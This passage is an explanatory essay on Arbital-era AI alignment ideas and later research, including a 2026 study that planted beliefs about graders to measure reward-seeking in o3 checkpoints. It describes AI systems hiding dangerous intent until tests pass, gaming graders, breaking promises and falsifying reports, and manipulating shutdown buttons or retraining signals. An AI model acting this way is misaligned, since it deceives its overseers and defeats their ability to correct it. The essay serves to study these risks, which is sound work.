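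In a reply that Arbital quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you repeatedly ask the stranger for a five-dollar bill and get one every time. Both an altruist and a con man would hand over the bills, so the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, is close to 1:1. If you thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the stranger was honest, they are still about 9 to 1 after a hundred bills.

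This is a good answer to the comparison with Hume. A con man has an obvious reason to be generous to someone he plans to cheat, but the sun has no reason to mislead anyone by rising. Arbital makes a similar point about sceptical theism. People would expect a con man to act friendly, but nobody who didn't already know about smallpox would expect a benevolent God to create it.

Tests are still useful despite this reply, because not every dangerous AI would hide that it is dangerous. Suppose someone gives an AI a 60 per cent chance of being safe, a 30 per cent chance of being openly dangerous, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and good at hiding it. If the tests catch every openly dangerous AI, a pass raises the chance that the AI is safe to 60/70, or about 86 per cent. More tests of the same sort can't raise it further. How worried we should be then depends on that 10 per cent, which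 the con man story doesn't help us estimate. Danaher's complaint that people in this debate treat bare possibilities as serious risks still applies to anyone who offers no estimate.

Yudkowsky concluded that the evidence has to come from something other than short-term behaviour. One option is to monitor the AI's thoughts and keep a record it can't erase, starting before it first thinks of hiding anything. Arbital compares such an AI to an entrepreneur who has worn a thought recorder since birth. Bostrom expected that an AI that had thought of deception would quickly conceal the thought, so the early start is important.

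### Models that learn what the grader wants

In experiments published in 2021 and 2022, Langosco, Shah and their colleagues showed a simple form of the problem in learned goals, which they called goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent playing a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but the two behaviours looked the same until the coin was moved. The result supports only the claim that a learned goal may fit just the situations in training, since the agent hadn't become any smarter and had no plan to deceive.

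Language models may have a similar problem with their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions looks the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what graders reward. Stating what the grader rewards in a prompt is unreliable, because a model may recognise the test. In a transcript that the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

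The researchers instead trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies use the style their grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and then with a fictional European law.

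They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during the run when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, with clear increases on some and mixed results on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

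In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its coding task without that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted the task completed at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise, as reported in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

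| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. The 9 per cent figure matters more, because a tester who saw only those runs would think the model was fairly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

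Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether the model was trying to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On the other three evaluations, it did worse with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. That version favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

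These results are good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks will be rewarded. They aren't evidence of a treacherous turn, because that would require the model to seek approval to serve a later goal, and the method can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the models that companies release.

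Researchers can read a model's thoughts to some extent, as Yudkowsky suggested doing, but its written reasoning is an incomplete record of them. The same paper cites a test by Anthropic of its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where its written reasoning didn't mention one.

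### One large step or many small ones

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) applies the argument about context disasters to superintelligence. Many of the problems do not appear at lower, safer levels of capability, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". Developers today get models to work by learning from repeated failures, but they cannot rely on that method if one failure could kill everyone. MIRI compares behavioural tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

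*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case. Its central claim is that no system ever needs to align one much smarter than itself. Developers would first train agents they could trust with machine-learning research that takes a human expert 12 months. They would then have these agents build a system that people could trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. Many copies of the weaker agent could check a single piece of the stronger agent's work. They could also test the stronger agent on problems whose answers they already had, such as forecasting past events.

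One objection is that this only divides one dangerous change into many small ones. The essay's answer is that the work put into oversight would grow with the AI's abilities. This deals with the workload, but mistakes could still accumulate. For example, if each of 50 steps had a 2 per cent chance of going wrong unnoticed, all 50 would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time. The plan therefore needs each system to be more reliable than the last, which the essay describes as plausible because a partly aligned AI could help build a better aligned one.

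Critics in the comments thought the plan assumed a solution at the start. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Software can check whether a model has altered its tests, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or helps it escape oversight. The essay grants that early agents might already be misaligned, and it disputes only that disaster is nearly certain.

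The two sides also disagreed about how much the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, says that in MIRI's story an AI's values become warped during a sudden burst of self-improvement. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that catastrophe would be the most likely outcome even if progress were relatively slow. Arbital's definition fits this reply, since an AI that improves gradually could still reach a point where it becomes able to take over.

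The essay on small steps also answers this. An early agent might be able to take over, but only by disobeying instructions on a research task very like the ones in its training. If it learned to follow instructions, there is little reason to expect it to stop at that point. But if it learned to satisfy its grader, as the late version of o3 did to some extent, it could stop obeying once it no longer expected anyone to check its work.

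## What later work did with the terms and the claims

Arbital closed before language models could discuss moral questions sensibly. Some of its terms were still in use in 2026, while newer ones had replaced others. A long argument about its claims on value identification began in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to everyday moral questions.

### The words

Many of the best-known terms on Arbital, such as value loading, value alignment, complexity of value and the treacherous turn, were older than the site. When the LessWrong team introduced the imported pages in 2025, it cited corrigibility and instrumental convergence as examples of well-known ideas. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some subgoals, such as gathering resources, are useful for almost any goal. Both ideas were in print before Arbital opened, though the person who recommended the collection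 said the pages still made such ideas crisper.

The LessWrong team chose 38 Arbital pages, which cover only some of the terms that Arbital introduced or spread. The team put nearest unblocked strategy and context disaster in the upper tier, for pages that are a good reading experience. It put edge instantiation and Goodhart's Curse in the lower tier, for pages that are less accessible or of less general interest. The selection does not include the pages on value identification and unforeseen maximum.

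The team also remarked that current terminology would call a context disaster "misgeneralization". This is only roughly right, because an AI can misgeneralise without becoming more capable, as the coin-seeking agent did when researchers moved the coin. Also, in a treacherous turn, the AI's goal may never change.

Arbital's vocabulary changed while people were still writing its pages. An early version of the heroin story was about a genie and used the term "nearest unblocked neighbor" for the pattern. Later edits replaced the genie with an AI and "neighbor" with "strategy". On the page about the value achievement dilemma, "value alignment problem" became "AI alignment problem". But Arbital's *List*, an index of "value-alignment subjects", kept the older name, and it grouped context disasters under "context change problems". Christiano used "AI control" until Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's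 at MIRI, suggested "AI alignment".

MIRI's other documents from these years share Arbital's problems and examples more than its terms. The abstract of the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named two main obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective function, and avoiding harm when that function doesn't quite match the designer's intentions. This is close to Arbital's division between value identification and corrigibility, but the abstract uses neither term. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as the first research area, and Arbital had a page called "Identifying ambiguous inductions".

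The talks show the same overlap. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. Later that year, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked what could be hard about pointing an agent at "intuitively intended values, meta-values, or simple tasks". MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk Soares gave at Google, uses the cauldron example that also appears on Arbital's edge instantiation page. Since the same few people wrote the pages and gave the talks, the overlap doesn't show that the pages shaped MIRI's language. The term "value identification" didn't catch on at MIRI, and Bensinger found no uses of it when he searched MIRI's website in 2023.

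The nearest current term is "outer alignment", which Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for the match between the training objective and what the developers want. "Inner alignment" is the match between that objective and the goal the trained system ends up with. Arbital's question was how to pinpoint valuable outcomes in the AI's decision-making, which involves some of both. If developers had a perfect training objective but the AI learned a different goal, they would have solved outer alignment without answering Arbital's question.

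The older terms are still in use outside MIRI's circle. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, describes a large technical literature on "value alignment". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses "complexity of value" for the difficulty of programming values explicitly, and credits works from 2011, 2012 and 2019. The 2011 and 2012 works are older than Arbital, so the term's survival owes little to the site.

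### What nobody had proposed by 2017

The clearest standard for judging later progress is in a February 2017 page, *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*. Yudkowsky (2017) distinguished the length of a description of human values from the length of a program that could find them. According to the complexity of value thesis, the description is long. But all the information in it must somehow be inside human brains, so a short program might be able to extract it by observing people. Yudkowsky called such a program a meta-rule and said nobody had proposed a satisfactory one, even in principle.

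The claim also has a narrow form, in which the program only has to identify a limited task. The example is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason to think a rule for this task had to be complex, but nobody had written even rough code for one that would work safely and reliably.

The page explains why programmers can't simply choose an AI's utility function later by sending it a signal. Suppose the AI should maximise one function if they send 1 and another if they send 2. If, to use invented numbers, it can score 60 on the first and 90 on the second, it does best by making sure the signal is 2, whatever the programmers want. An emergency button has similar weaknesses. People may notice a problem too late to press it, and some plans involve destroying the button or altering the person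 who presses it.

Perhaps the AI could also learn the meta-rule. The only proposal Yudkowsky knew of for this was to set up a channel for people to signal what is correct and have the AI search for programs that fit the signals. People would also have little reason to trust the learned rule after testing unless it had a short form they could read, because it might work on a small scale and then fail, like the smile goal.

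### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Critics of MIRI often said that it had expected AIs to have trouble understanding human values, and that language models had proved it wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejected this version of the criticism and offered a more careful one. Matthew Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He argued that MIRI had nevertheless expected two other things to be hard:

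- writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does
- getting an AI to care about maximising that function

A "human value function" differs from an AI's mere understanding of human values because people can use the function. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought its answers came close to an average person's judgement. He expected later models that could also handle images and other media to serve as an adequate human value function. The problem of getting an AI to care about human values would remain, but he thought MIRI should still become somewhat more optimistic.

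Barnett cited Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as evidence of MIRI's earlier views. In the essay, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, but the wish leaves out that she should arrive unhurt. Barnett took the problem in the story to be how to include in the wish all the judgements the person would make. He also quoted Soares, who wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

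Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AIs to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late to use the ability for alignment. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language skills like GPT-4's so early.

### Understanding and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant the former. Complexity makes this harder because more has to go into the preferences, all of it correctly. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be needed but were never the main obstacle.

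One commenter explained why preferences might be harder. An AI with false beliefs about human psychology will make mistakes, and correcting them will tend to improve its reasoning elsewhere, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics. Another commenter objected that developers choose what to reward, so training can punish bad behaviour just as it punishes bad predictions. The reply was that an AI could want to calculate digits of pi while believing it would get more digits by doing what its trainers wanted, so it would score as well in training as an AI with the intended goal.

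This answer works only for an AI that can reason about its training, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Other commenters doubted that the distinction between predicting and preferring was clear in language models. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, granted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the problem was making powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters.

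Soares replied differently, saying that it isn't enough for the function to answer moral questions as well as a person does, because the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful AI optimises for them. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such concepts. Soares said they couldn't do it directly, but sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by pointing an AI at what people would want after more thought. He expected much worse results from pointing the AI at a language model's picture of people, since small errors in that picture could lead to large differences in the outcome.

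Part of the dispute is whether a language model makes the target easier to describe. One commenter summarised Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others called this a bad comparison, because a stranger on the phone is too slow to consult about every decision and knows little about the situation. Building a language model into the AI removes the problem of speed and could give the model the same information as the rest of the system, but the AI could still find plans that the model wrongly rates as good.

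### How the dispute fits Arbital's wording

Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of alignment. Arbital's page on the problem of fully updated deference (an AI unsure of its goal may stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can) is evidence against him. In a passage that Barnett quoted, the page describes the "central problem of value identification in superintelligence" as finding a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. The page treats this problem as unsolved. A superintelligence could supply the description, so such a function "probably solves the whole problem".

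But the same passage requires value "in all its glory", which is much more than an average person's judgement. Barnett noticed this and answered that survival shouldn't require such a high standard. He may be right about what people need now, but that doesn't make GPT-4 a solution to the problem as Arbital posed it. Bensinger called the short page on value identification a stub and couldn't tell whether pinpointing outcomes "to an advanced agent" meant in its beliefs or in its goals. Goals seems the more likely reading, because Arbital's tree of problems refers to the AI's decision-making.

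The main obstacles on the meta-rules page are that the AI may interfere with the signal, that people make mistakes, and that nobody can be confident a learned rule will keep working. None of these is a failure to understand people, and GPT-4 removed none of them. However, Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody had a realistic scheme for identifying any goal to an AI whose picture of the world was rich enough to describe the real one. The only exception he gave was for programmers to inspect an advanced AI's picture of the world and write the goal by hand in its terms. Language models made identifying a goal much easier. A person can now name a task in English and usually get it done as intended, without knowing how the model represents any part of it.

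Barnett was therefore right that Arbital's writers saw saying what people want as a separate problem, and that language models have made real progress on it, but the problem as stated also included surviving pressure from a powerful optimiser, as his opponents argued. Two of them made partial concessions in the comments. Bensinger thought MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment in its introduction to corrigibility. Yudkowsky said language models might end up at the centre of advanced AI, which he called a small reason for optimism because human-readable sentences might then be essential to its thinking. He thought the success of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because its systems are so opaque.

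A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted his wording. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what their users mean and rarely follow instructions to a harmful literal extreme. The reward hacking described earlier limits this claim.

### Faces and maximisation

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, had made a similar argument in 2022. Nobody can write down everything that makes a face look right, yet programs that learn from photographs generate convincing faces with nothing important left out. She argued that an AI might learn human values just as well. Soares replied that the right comparison is with asking for the most face-like thing possible. A program that searches for the image a face recogniser scores highest can produce something nightmarish.

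Grace's defenders pointed out that good image generators don't work this way. They learn which images are realistic, and a recogniser only steers them among those. An AI could similarly look for good plans among plausible ones. Soares's defenders answered that this sacrifices quality to keep results typical, which matters little for faces but could matter a lot for plans.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an AI subtracts a penalty from each plan's score for every factor of ten by which the plan's probability falls below 1. A plan with a probability of 1 in 100, or 10^-2, receives two penalties.

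| Plan | Score | Probability | Total if each penalty is 1 | Total if each penalty is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use an ordinary treatment | 8 | 10^-2 | 6 | −2 |
| Develop a new cure | 60 | 10^-20 | 40 | −40 |
| Do something harmful that fools the scorer | 100 | 10^-30 | 70 | −50 |

The AI chooses the harmful plan with the small penalty and the ordinary treatment with the large one, and no penalty makes it choose the cure. If the harmful plan had a probability of 10^-60 instead, a penalty of 2 would make it choose the cure. This kind of planning is therefore both safe and useful only if harmful plans that fool the scorer are much stranger than the good plans people need. The success of face generators is little evidence on that question. One of Soares's defenders proposed a closer test, which was to train an image generator on everything except faces and then try to steer it into making good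 ones. He predicted that this would be very difficult or impossible.

### Values stated in ordinary language

Developers now rely on the ability that Barnett described. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that states values in ordinary language and gives reasons for them. In Arbital's terms, the document makes a choice about value selection, a part of the problem that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found alignment papers had neglected. It also partly addresses value identification. Its writers don't need to define honesty or harm from scratch, because the model has already learned how people use those words.

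The reasons are meant to help with cases the document doesn't mention. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls handling such cases the value generalization problem. A man named Ben can tell an AI what he thinks of tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise, but he would also care about many outcomes he has never mentioned or even imagined, and the AI has to predict his views on those. This is difficult because people's values depend heavily on context, and the problem grows more serious as AI becomes more capable. A reason gives the model more information to generalize from than a bare rule does, much as Armstrong hoped a robot could learn what several bans had in common.

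Training still has to get the model to act on the constitution. It also has to do the rest of value identification, which is to make the model's working idea of harm match what the constitution's writers had in mind, even in situations unlike any in training. People can read the constitution but not what the model learns from it, so Yudkowsky's 2017 worry about learned rules still applies.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed statement of values, including constitutional principles, is enough for increasingly capable and autonomous AI. It argues that human values are too varied for one consistent statement to cover completely, and that advanced AIs will change the world for which the statement was written. The paper objects only to a specification that "defends itself against revision", not to writing values down. Anthropic can revise its document whenever it likes, but a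 revision changes the model's behaviour only if the model can be retrained and doesn't resist. Arbital treated this as a separate problem, corrigibility.
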